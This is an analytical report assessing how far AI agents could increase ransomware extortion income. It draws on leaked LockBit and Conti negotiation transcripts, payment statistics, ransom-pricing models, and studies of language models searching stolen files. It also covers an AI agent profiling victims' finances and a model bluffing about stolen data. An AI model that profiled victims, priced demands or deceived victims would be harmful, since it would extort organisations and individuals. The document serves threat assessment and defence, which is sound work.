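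The order is less certain than the word "playbook" suggests. Negotiators often take more than three hours to reply, so the three-hour rule splits many conversations. Castaño and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the opening demand does not lead to anything else in the final diagram. The groups also overlap heavily, scoring 0.12 on a standard measure of separation where 1 means distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The study is good evidence that LockBit's affiliates kept returning to the same few subjects, but weaker evidence that they followed a fixed sequence.

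Cerutti and colleagues used the Ransomchats transcripts to study order in a different way. A language model classified every message by its function (such as giving an instruction or evaluating an offer) and its type of argument, and people reviewed the results. To compare short conversations with long ones, the researchers divided each into 20 equal parts.

The early parts were mostly instructions, statements about the situation and efforts to keep the conversation going. Bargaining increased from about the fourth part and was the most common activity in the middle, when both sides argued about what was fair or affordable. Towards the end, the conversation returned to facts, such as confirmations of payment and technical details. This pattern combines messages from attackers and victims, so it does not show how predictable the attackers were on their own. The study also did not test which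 arguments brought the price down.

The most direct evidence of routine comes from Marchive, who found the same script in 17 of his more than 150 negotiations, another in eight and a third in three. Those add up to at most 28 negotiations, so most attackers were not copying one of these scripts word for word. But the reuse shows that some attackers saw little need to write something new for each victim.

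A current language model could write most of this correspondence, which suggests that agents could do the job. It also suggests that they would add little, since copying a script already takes almost no effort.

### Discounts

Victims who bargain often get large reductions. Techzine reports that LockBit affiliates lowered their demand from $120,000 to $40,000 in one case and from $80,000 to $50,000 in another. Hack and Wu describe a victim who talked a $13 million demand down to $500,000, and another who saved only $50,000 on a demand of $2 million. Two companies that each faced a demand of $1 million paid $350,000 and $150,000. Channel Futures' *NCC Group*, an article about the same research, puts the discounts at 10 to 90 per cent and says two-thirds of them were over half. The $13 million and $2 million cases both fall outside that range.

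The average discount depends on whether victims who got none are included. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) analysed 237 of the public transcripts and found an average reduction of 22 per cent for the Akira group. Ransomware.live gives 53 per cent, probably because it leaves out victims who got no discount. Only 44 per cent of the Akira talks in the study led to a negotiated price, and if the whole reduction is attributed to those, the average rises to about 51 per cent. For LockBit 3.0, the study gives 8 per cent and Ransomware.live 45 per cent. The same correction closes only part of that gap, so the two sources must also differ in some other way.

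Some discounts appear to follow a simple rule. Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Chats* lists settlements with the group Nightspire, including one at exactly half the opening demand and another at exactly three-quarters. A criminal who takes a round fraction off the price does not need AI to calculate it. To raise his income, an agent would have to find a better figure than the rule gives.

Agents could also negotiate for longer. Meurs and colleagues found that no victim paid in the 43 negotiations with ten messages or fewer, while 45 per cent paid in the 22 with more than 100. Victims who have decided to pay have a reason to keep writing, if only to lower the price and arrange the transfer, while those who have decided to refuse can stop, so these figures don't show that longer conversations persuade people to pay. In a separate set of 481 attacks known to Dutch police or an incident response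 company, the same researchers found that negotiations lasting more days were less likely to end in payment. An agent that sent more messages might therefore prolong the talks without changing the outcome.

Hack and Wu draw a stronger conclusion from their settlements. They argue that attackers knew before the talks began how much victims would pay, because the ransoms bore some relation to the victims' revenue. But Hack and Wu had revenue figures for only 32 of the 116 companies that paid in the first dataset. Among those 32, the ransom ranged from $363 to $78,257 per million dollars of revenue, so the highest rate was more than 200 times the lowest. The relation with revenue could arise because bigger companies can afford more, and the spread is wide enough that attackers could have badly misjudged what their victims would pay.

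### Cases that did not fit the routine

Some negotiations needed more than a script, and many of these depended on what the attacker had found in the stolen files. Techzine reports that LockBit raised one demand to $4.5 million after discovering that the victim had $5 million of insurance cover. According to Castaño and colleagues, an affiliate in another case referred to the balance on the victim's bank statements. In both cases, someone had to find the relevant document and work out how it should affect the ransom demand.

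Other attackers did this badly or not at all. One justified a demand of $28.75 million from a Fortune 500 company by estimating the labour needed to restore its servers. The company paid $14.4 million. Hack and Wu doubt that he had looked closely at its accounts, and suggest that people who can break into companies may not be able to read complex financial statements. An agent could have read the accounts for him, but the transcript doesn't show whether that would have raised the ransom.

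An attacker also doesn't always need to know what data he has. Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us* reports that Conti's members often told victims they had taken all their data when they had only a fraction of it. An AI agent would have had to be willing to bluff in the same way, since describing the stolen data accurately would have weakened the claim. An attacker's description of his own leverage in the logs is therefore not evidence that he had it.

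LockBit's affiliates often referred to a boss who had the final word, and a negotiator in Hack and Wu's second dataset said he had consulted one before cutting a demand from $1 million to $350,000. Negotiators may sometimes have invented the boss to make an offer look final. If the boss was real, replacing the negotiator with an agent that needed approval (level 2) would not have removed the delay of waiting for his decision.

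A LockBit affiliate attacked a Russian state-owned construction company and demanded $50,000, despite the service's rule against attacking Russian organisations. An administrator took over the chat, switched to Russian and supplied a free decryption tool, but it didn't work. The administrator blamed the affiliate, and LockBit suspended the affiliate's account. An AI agent handling such a case would have to recognise that it should stop bargaining and call in a person.

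Participants also might not know who was on the other side. One victim, attacked through RansomHub, was puzzled to find himself dealing with LockBit. The affiliate had switched services and taken the stolen data with him. Hack and Wu describe outsiders getting into private chats and disrupting the talks. In the LockBit data, some chats received visits over such long periods that Castaño and colleagues suspect researchers were checking for new messages. During talks that ended in payment, one victim's negotiator asked how to join the criminals' business.

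Attackers also applied pressure outside the chat. LevelBlue's *Inside Black Basta* describes the group's use of human callers, and Forescout found a LockBit affiliate who telephoned victims repeatedly and flooded their employees' inboxes. Chat transcripts include little or none of this, and a test in which two models exchange written offers would also leave it out.

### How much labour an agent could save

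The LockBit data contain 4,423 messages over 132 days, or 33.5 a day, including those written by victims and those the platform sent automatically. If a person had spent five minutes on each message, the whole service would have needed less than three hours of work a day, spread over 73 affiliate accounts. Even at 15 minutes each, the work would have been about one full-time job.

The calculation covers only the correspondence, not the time spent reading stolen files, researching the victim's finances, consulting the boss and repairing decryption tools. It also averages out busy periods, and a victim may write at three in the morning. Conti staggered its employees' shifts so that someone was always available to answer victims or fix technical problems, according to Krebs on Security (2022). An AI agent could provide the same coverage without shifts.

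Conti's internal chats give some idea of how a larger group divided its labour. KELA identified separate teams of negotiators and of researchers who gathered public information about victims. A salary message found by the security company Varonis lists 62 people in the main team, 29 in two reverse-engineering teams, six new programmers and four researchers. It does not list negotiators separately, so the size of that team is unknown.

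Ruellan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about specialisation. They used a statistical model to sort the words of the 137 most talkative members into five topics, one of which was customer service and problem solving. Only 4 per cent of the members kept mainly to one topic, and the researchers call the rest all-rounders. But the model measured what people wrote about rather than what their jobs were, so a full-time negotiator who also discussed his pay and his software would have looked like an all-rounder. Both studies still found that much of the group's work was not technical.

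LockBit's affiliates were often slow to answer, even though they apparently had little correspondence to handle. The Chinese manufacturer whose files stayed locked after it paid had bargained a $15,000 demand down to $6,000. It paid on 24 March 2025 and asked for help on 30 March. The affiliate replied that they were very busy and that the boss often took three to five days to answer. On 12 April he blamed the victim's antivirus software. When the victim, apparently with help from a recovery company, asked for the program that had encrypted the files, he said he had already deleted it. He did not answer the victim's last message, sent on 21 April.

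The same affiliate had added seven new victims between 19 and 30 March, so he had time, but little reason to spend it on someone who had already paid. An agent could have replied within seconds at almost no cost, but a quick reply would not have recovered the manufacturer's files without a working tool. The problem was not limited to LockBit. ExploitWhispers accused members of Black Basta of taking payments without supplying working tools. In the data from Dutch police and the incident response company, 11 of 119 paying victims received no key, or one that was late or only partly worked.

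Affiliates also gave up on some victims who had not paid. Forescout examined 20 of the LockBit attacks in detail and found five in which the affiliate stopped pursuing payment without publishing the data. In one of them, a maker of home appliance parts received a demand for 0.8 bitcoin and the conversation then stopped, while the affiliate went on attacking others. Forescout suggests that such affiliates lacked time or thought the likely return was too small.

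These abandoned victims are the best support in the logs for Anthropic's conclusion that agents make smaller victims worth pursuing. But some of them had stopped replying and may already have decided not to pay. Typical LockBit ransoms were also about $21,000, so it would take many extra payments to match one large ransom. H-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta* (2025), a bulletin for healthcare organisations, says that the group preferred a few companies with high revenue to many random targets. Such a group would gain more from better information about each victim than from spending less on correspondence.

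Black Basta's chats show how it looked for that information. Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder* (2025) describes the same filtering of compromised networks that the NCSC reported. SecurityWeek reports that Black Basta then looked up victims in ZoomInfo, a commercial database of companies, to help decide how much to demand. An agent could do much of this sorting, which a count of messages to victims does not include.

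### Which negotiations are missing

Unlike the other sources, the LockBit leak contains conversations that nobody selected for publication, so it includes failures, silences and ransoms of a few thousand dollars, which a collector might have ignored. But it covers only one service, after an international police operation had seized much of its infrastructure in 2024. LockBit's income fell by almost 80 per cent that year. Of the 75 accounts in the database, 62 were labelled "newbie", and the service had opened a programme that anyone could join for $777. The slow replies and small ransoms may therefore be typical of beginners rather than of the gangs that earn the most.

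Ransomchats covers more groups, but it includes only transcripts that reached its collectors. Meurs and colleagues say that criminals had already published the chats on their leak sites. Gangs mostly use those sites against victims who refuse to pay, so those transcripts would make payment look rarer than it is. Transcripts disclosed by incident responders could have the opposite effect, because victims who hire them may be richer and more willing to negotiate.

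The differences between groups suggest that payment rates depend heavily on which negotiations were collected. On Ransomware.live, Nightspire's victims paid in ten of 11 negotiations and DragonForce's in none of 23. DragonForce has sometimes received payments, as Uren reported, so its successful negotiations must be missing from the collection. The overall payment rate of 27.7 per cent is an average over samples like these, so it should not be applied to ransomware victims in general.

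Skilled negotiators may also be missing from the public logs. Hack and Wu advise victims to move the talks to another channel because strangers can get into the criminals' chats. Victims who follow this advice leave little or nothing for anyone collecting chat logs to find. An agent that did well against the victims in the public logs might therefore do worse against a professional.

Victims who never reply are the hardest to count. Some restore their systems from backups, some refuse on principle and some may never open the ransom note. They leave either an empty chat or none at all, so the logs contain almost no information about why they didn't reply. Transcripts used to train or test an agent would therefore come mostly from victims who chose to talk.

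It is also unclear how much of the writing was done without AI. H-ISAC lists ChatGPT among the tools that Black Basta's members frequently discussed in their chats, which end in September 2024, before LockBit's begin. Some LockBit affiliates may already have used a model to translate or polish their messages. The older transcripts, from before late 2022, are a safer baseline for measuring uplift, but ransomware groups and their victims behaved differently then.

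## How often victims pay, and how much

Roughly one in five victims who hire a professional negotiator now pays the ransom. Figures like this are the baseline for any claim that AI agents will raise criminals' income, but they depend heavily on which victims each source counts. Payment rates published in 2026 range from 15 to 48 per cent, and median payments from about $60,000 to $769,000.

### The newest figures

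Coveware negotiates with extortionists for the organisations they attack, and publishes quarterly figures from its cases. In the third quarter of 2026, just over 20 per cent of incidents ended in a payment, with a median of $400,000 and a mean of $1,025,278, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The payment rate had been 19 per cent a quarter earlier, which Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) describes as the lowest on record. Just under 21 per cent of the 29 clients of GuidePoint's negotiators paid in the third quarter, at an average of $321,000, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026).

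Criminals' income from ransomware was probably flat between 2024 and 2025. The only one of these sources with a yearly total is Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports $820 million in payments for 2025, 8 per cent less than the $892 million for 2024. But the 2025 figure is a first count, while the 2024 figure is a revised one. The first count for 2024 was $813 million before later discoveries raised it, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to rise too, approaching or passing $900 million.

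Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports the highest payment rate, 48 per cent among organisations whose data the attackers encrypted. It surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year.

| Source and period | Who is counted | Share who paid | Median payment | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter 2026 | Its clients | Just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |
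| Coveware, second quarter 2026 | Its clients | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| GuidePoint, third quarter 2026 | Its 29 negotiation clients | Just under 21% | Not given | $321,000 |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees and encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 | Not given |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments traced on blockchains | 28% | $59,556 | Not given |

### Why the sources disagree

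Much of the gap between Sophos and the others comes from the denominator. Sophos's 48 per cent covers only the 1,214 organisations, out of 2,158 surveyed, whose data attackers encrypted. That makes about 583 payers, or 27 per cent of all those surveyed. This is close to Chainalysis's 28 per cent, but only by coincidence. The survey total includes many organisations that stopped the attack early and so had no reason to hire a negotiator.

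Among seriously affected victims, Sophos' respondents still paid more than twice as often as Coveware's clients. Milder cases at Coveware probably don't explain the difference. GuidePoint says that its own engagements lean towards severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying, and that many of its clients have insurance. Coveware's advice may explain part of the difference, since it tells clients to start by assuming they won't pay. Coveware also says that its cases are not a representative sample of the market.

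Chainalysis's rate is the hardest to interpret. It appears to compare payments with the number of victims that criminals claim on their leak sites, which is an unreliable measure of attacks. Some groups reposted old victims or copied other groups' victims in 2025, and GuidePoint notes that groups often remove victims who pay. According to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, Chainalysis's rate was 62.8 per cent in 2024, so it more than halved in a year. Coveware's average fell only from about 30 to 24 per cent over the same period. Much of the fall in Chainalysis's rate probably came from the 50 per cent rise in claimed victims, and less of it from victims deciding not to pay.

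The long decline is better supported. In figures from Coveware by Veeam, the average yearly payment rate fell from 77 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2025. Any comparison of extortion before and after agents became common must allow for that decline, because a level payment rate could hide some uplift from agents.

Differences in victim size explain most of the spread in the medians. Sophos surveyed only organisations with at least 100 employees, while Chainalysis includes any ransom it can trace, however small. In the Sophos survey, payers with revenue below $50 million paid a median of $50,000, which is close to Chainalysis's figure for all victims. Those with revenue above $5 billion paid a median of $5.7 million. The median didn't always rise with revenue, though. Organisations with revenue of $250 million to $500 million paid a median of $2 million, four times as much as those in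 the next band up.

Chainalysis's total is also a minimum. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, explains that blockchain analysts report only what they can establish with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so they miss a good deal of crime. Data from Sophos and Coveware can't be used to estimate what they miss, because nobody knows how many attacks the two companies' samples represent.

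In the Sophos survey, 507 organisations disclosed both the demand and what they paid. The median payment was 90 per cent of the demand, and 18 per cent paid more than the attackers first asked. The median discount is much smaller than many in the leaked negotiations. If the survey is right, an agent that refused to lower its demand would gain only about a ninth more from the median payer, unless it also opened with a higher demand.

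### A few payments dominate the mean

One enormous payment raises the mean but hardly changes the median, because the median is the middle payment. In Coveware's data for the second quarter of 2026, the mean was more than 12 times the median.

Coveware doesn't give its number of cases, but the percentages it publishes for victims' industries and sizes that quarter all fit whole numbers out of 99, which suggests it had 99 cases. At a payment rate of 19 per cent, about 19 victims paid, and at the published mean their payments totalled about $36 million. The ten smallest payments were at most $150,000 each, or $1.5 million together, so the other nine victims must have paid more than $34 million, an average of about $3.8 million each. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the high mean to a handful of payments to suppress stolen data, many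 of them linked to a Silent Ransom Group campaign against prominent law firms.

With around 20 payments a quarter, even the median is unstable. Starting in the third quarter of 2025, the quarterly medians were $140,000, $325,000, $300,000, $150,000 and $400,000. GuidePoint's sample is smaller still, with six payments among 29 clients, so the true payment rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 38 per cent. If one of these series jumped after criminals adopted a new AI model, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model caused the jump.

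For estimating criminals' income, the mean is the right average despite its instability, because the rare large payments are part of what they earn. Multiplying it by the payment rate gives the expected ransom per case, including the victims who pay nothing:

- GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026: about $66,000
- Coveware, fourth quarter of 2025: about $118,000
- Coveware, second quarter of 2026: about $357,000.

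All three describe victims who had called in professionals. In the LockBit leak, the equivalent figure was about $2,900 per victim, excluding the disputed $2 million ransom. If an agent earned its operator $50,000 per victim, that would be a large increase for a LockBit beginner but no increase for a gang that extorts Coveware's clients.

### Insurance, stolen data and backups

In their 2023 paper *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs and colleagues used their set of 481 Dutch attacks to examine why some victims pay and others refuse. They modelled first whether the victim paid and then how much.

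Victims who could recover from backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay than victims who could not. Insurance and data theft had no clear effect on how often victims paid, but insured victims paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones, and victims of data theft paid 5.5 times as much as other victims.

None of these figures comes from an experiment, and a statistical model can adjust only for recorded differences. The effect of backups is the most likely to be causal, because a victim that can restore its files doesn't need the key, and the difference is so large that unrecorded factors are unlikely to explain all of it. They could explain some of it, since an organisation that tests its backups has probably prepared in other ways too. Some victims with backups still pay. In the Sophos survey, 66 per cent of organisations with encrypted data restored from backups and 48 per cent paid, so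 at least 14 per cent did both.

The insurance figure is harder to interpret. Insurance could increase ransoms directly, by giving victims money to pay with and by prompting attackers to demand more, as the LockBit affiliate did after finding a policy. But organisations that buy cyber insurance may also have more to lose, in which case they would pay more even without it.

The case that data theft itself raises ransoms is the weakest of the three, because attackers choose whom to steal from. If they put more effort into rich victims, data theft and large ransoms will occur together even if the theft doesn't increase the payment. An operator whose agent copied files from every network it entered therefore shouldn't expect 5.5 times the usual payment. The sample also consists of ransomware attacks, so the estimate mostly reflects theft combined with encryption and can't be applied to data-only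 extortion.

### Paying for a key and paying for silence

An agent that only steals data depends on victims paying for silence, which is a worse purchase than a decryption key because a victim can test a key at once but can never confirm that every copy of its files is gone. When police raided LockBit in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete after payment. More recently, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private. Payment also doesn't remove a victim's legal duty to report a breach.

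In Coveware's cases, the difference in how often victims pay on these terms is small and inconsistent, although one would expect far fewer to pay. The figures for 2025 come from TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* and Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

| Quarter | Payment rate, all cases | Payment rate, data-only cases |
|---|---|---|
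| Third quarter 2025 | 23% | 19% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 20% | About 25% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 19% | 15% |

Coveware says that both rates rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026. It considers encryption more effective than data theft alone at making victims pay, but at the end of 2025, victims of data-only extortion paid more often than its clients as a whole. With about 100 cases a quarter, a few victims' decisions could change which group pays more often.

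Payment amounts have varied just as much. In its report on the fourth quarter of 2025, Coveware wrote that data theft alone rarely led to large settlements. Two quarters later, payments to keep stolen data from being released raised the mean payment to $1.9 million.

In each of its five mass-theft campaigns, Cl0p exploited a flaw in one widely used product, copied data from many of the product's users and extorted them separately. Coveware estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, and close to 20 per cent in the second, in early 2023. In the third, which exploited the file transfer program MOVEit later that year, about 2.5 per cent paid. Coveware recorded no payments in the fourth, in 2024, and very few victims engaged with the group in the fifth, in 2025.

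Although the payment rate fell, the number of victims who paid rose at first. The first campaign hit somewhat more than 100 organisations, so about 25 paid. MOVEit affected 2,000 to 3,000, and 2.5 per cent of those is 50 to 75. For a time, volume more than made up for victims' growing reluctance, and volume is what agents are most likely to add. But volume can't make up for a payment rate close to zero. Coveware attributes the fall to organisations learning that paying achieves little. The 2025 campaign supports this, because the stolen data were often sensitive and victims generally couldn't establish what Cl0p had taken, two conditions that had favoured payment in 2021.

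Groups that attack many victims can still have a high payment rate. Akira, which encrypts its victims' files, attacked record numbers of mid-sized companies in the summer of 2025. According to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), this approach generally brings lower ransom demands but a higher payment rate than average.

Whether victims pay also depends on what the stolen files contain. In another campaign, in 2026, Cl0p took mostly engineering files and product specifications. It named about 71 victims, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments by the time Hinton wrote. By contrast, the payments that GuidePoint attributes to ShinyHunters in 2026 average about $600,000 per victim. GuidePoint says this is because customers' personal data bring more regulatory pressure than intellectual property does. An agent that could tell the two apart before its operator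 spent effort on a victim would be useful, but it could not make victims more worried about a leak of engineering files.

Data-only extortion would avoid the problem that ruined the first JADEPUFFER attack, because there is no encryption key to lose. But victims would be paying for a promise not to release the stolen data, which they have good reason to doubt. The large payments to the Silent Ransom Group are also a poor guide to what an AI agent could earn, because the group's members phoned employees and sometimes walked into law offices posing as IT staff.

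### Individuals

Extortion of private individuals involves many more victims and much smaller sums. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 86,415 complaints of extortion in 2024, with losses of about $143 million, or a mean of roughly $1,700 per complaint. It also counted almost 55,000 reports of sexual extortion, in which the criminal threatens to share intimate images, with losses of about $33.5 million, or roughly $610 per report.

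These means understate the average payment because many people who complain have paid nothing. Those who did pay lost more than $610 on average, but the number who paid can't be worked out from the totals. Complaint data also leave out most of the money. For the same year, the FBI recorded 3,156 ransomware complaints with losses of about $12.5 million, while Chainalysis traced $892 million in ransomware payments. Victims of sexual extortion may be even less willing to report it, out of shame or because they are children.

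At $610 a complaint, nearly 1,700 complaints add up to one mean payment by a Coveware client, so labour limits this crime more than it limits ransomware. A model could supply that labour, as the dating-app company's use of Claude suggests. But money is a poor measure of the harm. Between October 2021 and March 2023, US authorities linked at least 20 suicides to the financial sexual extortion of minors.

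## Testing whether an agent could profile a victim and price a demand

Experiments show that language models can find sensitive material in large collections of files at low cost. The two main studies did not test whether a model could turn what it found into a well-judged ransom demand. That is harder, because a company's files may include its bank balance and insurance cover but rarely the most it would pay an extortionist, which often nobody at the company has decided.

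### What information is worth

Suppose three victims have reservation prices of $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000, and an extortionist must send them all the same demand and refuse to bargain. All three pay at $40,000 and two pay at $60,000, so either price earns $120,000. Only one pays at $100,000. If he knew every victim's limit, he could demand exactly that and earn $200,000, so perfect information is worth $80,000 to him.

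Poor information about victims' limits can leave him worse off than having none. If he overestimates each limit by 25 per cent, he demands $50,000, $75,000 and $125,000, and earns nothing. If he underestimates each by 25 per cent, he earns $150,000. If each estimate is equally likely to be 25 per cent too high or too low, he earns $75,000 on average, well below what the best single price would have earned.

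Bargaining can correct estimates that were too high. A discount of one-fifth would bring each of the three excessive demands down to exactly what the victim would pay, and the extortionist would collect the full $200,000. Bargaining can therefore partly substitute for information, but victims also claim to be poorer than they are, and an extortionist who knows nothing about their finances can't tell when to stop lowering the demand. Bargaining also does little to correct an estimate that was too low, since a victim has no reason to offer more than the opening demand.

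### One price or many

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, put this problem in general form. Each victim i has a limit vᵢ, which combines the value of the lost files, trust that the criminals will return them and willingness to give criminals money. Someone who values her files at $1,000 but has no confidence in getting them back has a limit of zero. If pᵢ is the ransom demanded, c the cost of handling a payment and F the fixed cost of running the operation, then

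profit = Σ (pᵢ − c) − F,

where the sum covers only the victims who pay, meaning those for whom pᵢ is no more than vᵢ.

For a single price, the model assumes that criminals know how limits are spread across their victims but can't tell one victim from another. The most profitable price p then satisfies

(p − c) / p = −1 / η(p),

where η(p) is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in the number of payers when the ransom rises by 1 per cent. If handling a payment costs almost nothing, the best price is the one at which a 1 per cent increase would lose 1 per cent of the payers. Many victims refuse at that price. If the number of payers falls in a straight line as the ransom rises, fewer than half of them pay. A payment rate of 20 per cent, like the one among Coveware's clients, is therefore not evidence that criminals price badly.

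Setting a separate price for each victim raises profit because the extortionist can charge more to victims willing to pay more and less to those who would otherwise refuse. An agent that priced well could therefore raise both the payment rate and the average ransom. In 2017, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought such pricing was a long way off. The Shade ransomware already spied on victims' finances to set its demands, but they considered this too slow, too hard to scale and likely to make the criminals easier to trace. An agent could read many victims' files at once, which weakens the objections about time and scale.

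In a survey accompanying the model, 149 people in Canterbury, with an average age of 24, said what the files on their computers were worth to them. Based on their answers, an extortionist charging everyone the same ransom would earn the most by demanding about £950. Only about 10 per cent of people would pay, but the average income per victim would be £99, compared with about £60 at a price of £150. People valued their files at £547 on average, so charging each person their own limit would have earned more than five times as much as the best single price. In the three-victim example, knowing each victim's limit raised earnings by only two-thirds.

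The difference arises because the survey answers were much more spread out. Only a fifth of people named £400 or more, so a few very high answers must account for much of the £547 average. That average is also for the compensation people would want for losing their files. When asked what they would pay to recover them, they gave an average of £276. These figures can't be applied directly to companies, but there too, information is worth more when victims differ more. Organisations differ enormously in what they can pay, although their published revenue shows part of that difference.

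The model has a bargaining version too, in which the two sides take turns to make offers. If the criminal knows the victim's limit v, the predicted ransom is

p = [(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B)] × (v − c) + c.

Here δ_A measures the criminal's patience and δ_B the victim's. A value of 0.9 means that a dollar received one round later is worth 90 cents now. With a limit of $100,000 and no handling cost, a criminal at 0.99 gets about $92,000 from a victim at 0.90, but only about $50,000 from a victim who is equally patient. The paper concludes that victims gain nothing from bargaining when the criminal is very patient, but this holds only if the victim is much less patient. An agent would therefore need to know the victim's limit and also judge how much delay costs the victim. That cost is high for a haulier whose dispatch system is down and perhaps very low for a company facing data-only extortion.

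Hernandez-Castro and colleagues expected criminals who don't know a victim's limit to do best by refusing to bargain, because word of one discount would lead every later victim to hold out for another. The leaked negotiations show that many gangs haggle anyway. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason: a criminal who guesses too high and rejects all counteroffers gets nothing. In the paper's model, the victim's limit is the lower of what it can afford and what recovering its data is still worth. The value of recovery shrinks as the interruption continues, because paying can't undo losses that have already happened, so an estimate that was right on the day of the attack may be too high a week later.

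### Finding the facts in stolen files

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find valuable secrets in several kinds of data. Much of the data came from Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed in 2001. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University built a ransomware prototype that used a model to select files, and ran it on test machines with sensitive files planted among ordinary ones.

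| Study | Task and data | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Find passwords in about 500,000 Enron emails | Over 600 found, more than 95% of those flagged being correct; a conventional tool found just over 300, with just under 70% correct | $60 to $100 with the cheapest models; $1.50 with the conventional tool |
| Carlini and colleagues | Describe the relationships of 150 Enron employees from their emails | One extramarital affair correctly identified | Several thousand dollars |
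| Carlini and colleagues | Find incriminating talk in 680 Enron recordings, about 23 hours in all | Three clear cases | Up to $15 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Find US social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages | 708 correct out of 767 flagged; conventional tools found 142 | Not given |
| Carlini and colleagues | Find sensitive financial images among 1 million from the web | 12 genuine out of 210 flagged | About $10,000 |
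| Raz and colleagues | Pick out ten planted files among 200 to 500, in 30 runs with two models | 63% found by the smaller model, 69% by the larger | About $0.70 for a complete run |

The models were good at finding items with a recognisable form, such as passwords. Pricing a demand depends more on combining hints from many messages, which is how the model uncovered the affair. Only one of the models tested did that reliably. Nobody has a full list of the secrets in the Enron emails, so the number it missed is unknown. The emails have also been public for more than twenty years, and the model's training data may have included them or articles about them, which would not help it with a freshly stolen archive.

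Valuable items were rare among the web images, so each one was expensive to find. Of the 210 images that the model flagged as financially sensitive, people judged 187 to be harmless, such as stock photographs of bank cards. The search cost about one cent per image, which came to more than $800 for each of the 12 genuine finds. A company's finance folder would contain a much higher share of useful documents, so the cost per find there should be far lower.

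In the New York University tests, the larger model found 83 per cent of the planted files on a personal computer and 78 per cent on a company server, but only 48 per cent on an industrial controller, where the important files kept equipment running and contained little private information. The models chose from a list of files, and many of the planted ones had names that revealed their contents, such as a tax return labelled as one. Files in real archives are less clearly named. The paper also doesn't report how many ordinary files the models picked by mistake. Another of its tables shows the larger model finding all ten files in almost every run, which is inconsistent with an average of 69 per cent. The lower figure is safer to use.

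The prototype also needed code from the model to read the files it had chosen. The larger model often refused to provide it, and this step succeeded in only 10 to 40 per cent of its runs, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for the smaller model. Raz and colleagues count a successful ransom note in every run, but in the one run they describe in detail, the model had refused to read the files and the note was not personalised. They did not study negotiation or payment, or assess whether the sums demanded suited the victims. Their argument that personal details make victims more likely to pay is plausible but untested, because the study involved no real victims.

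Models have improved since both studies, so the accuracy figures are best read as a minimum. Prices have also fallen. Carlini and colleagues found that a small model was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

They also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail, he loses only 10 per cent of the value. This is reasonable for searching, where someone can check and discard a false alarm, but much less so for pricing. An estimate slightly above the victim's limit can lose the whole ransom if the criminal won't bargain, and since a few large payments make up most of what criminals earn, one bad estimate could cost more than the agent saved on all the others.

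### What inside knowledge was worth

The leaked records show that human gangs already look into victims' finances and insurance, much as GTG-2002's agent did. A person can look up a company's revenue in a minute, so an agent would have an advantage mostly with documents that nobody had time to read, such as an insurance policy among 100,000 files.

A US criminal case gives some idea of what such knowledge is worth. Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, criminals using the BlackCat ransomware service paid him for confidential information about his clients' negotiating positions. In July 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware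 negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that he also disclosed the clients' insurance policy limits. All five clients he betrayed paid ransoms between April and September 2023, totaling $75.3 million.

Martino and two other security professionals also attacked five companies themselves in 2023, without an informant. Only one paid. Security Affairs' *Former cybersecurity employees attempted to extort five U.S. companies in 2023* puts that payment at about $1.27 million, after a demand of about $10 million. The other four refused demands as low as $300,000.

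The two groups aren't comparable, so the difference between five payments out of five and one out of five isn't good evidence of a large effect. Martino earned his share only when a client paid, so he may have sold information mainly about clients who seemed likely to pay. Prosecutors may also have built their case around clients who paid. The clients had already hired a negotiator, and three of them were able to pay more than $16 million each.

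The amounts are also hard to interpret because the charging document does not give the original demands made to the five clients, as Thaler (2026) points out in *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*. One case can be partly reconstructed from DataBreach.com's *Ransomware negotiator stole at least $10M while selling out his own clients* (2026), which summarises the statement of facts that Martino signed. In the official chat, he offered $1 million on behalf of a hospitality company and argued that paying $17 million could put it out of business. The company paid about $16.48 million. If $17 million was the demand, the discount was 3 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the attack where Martino and his partners had no inside knowledge.

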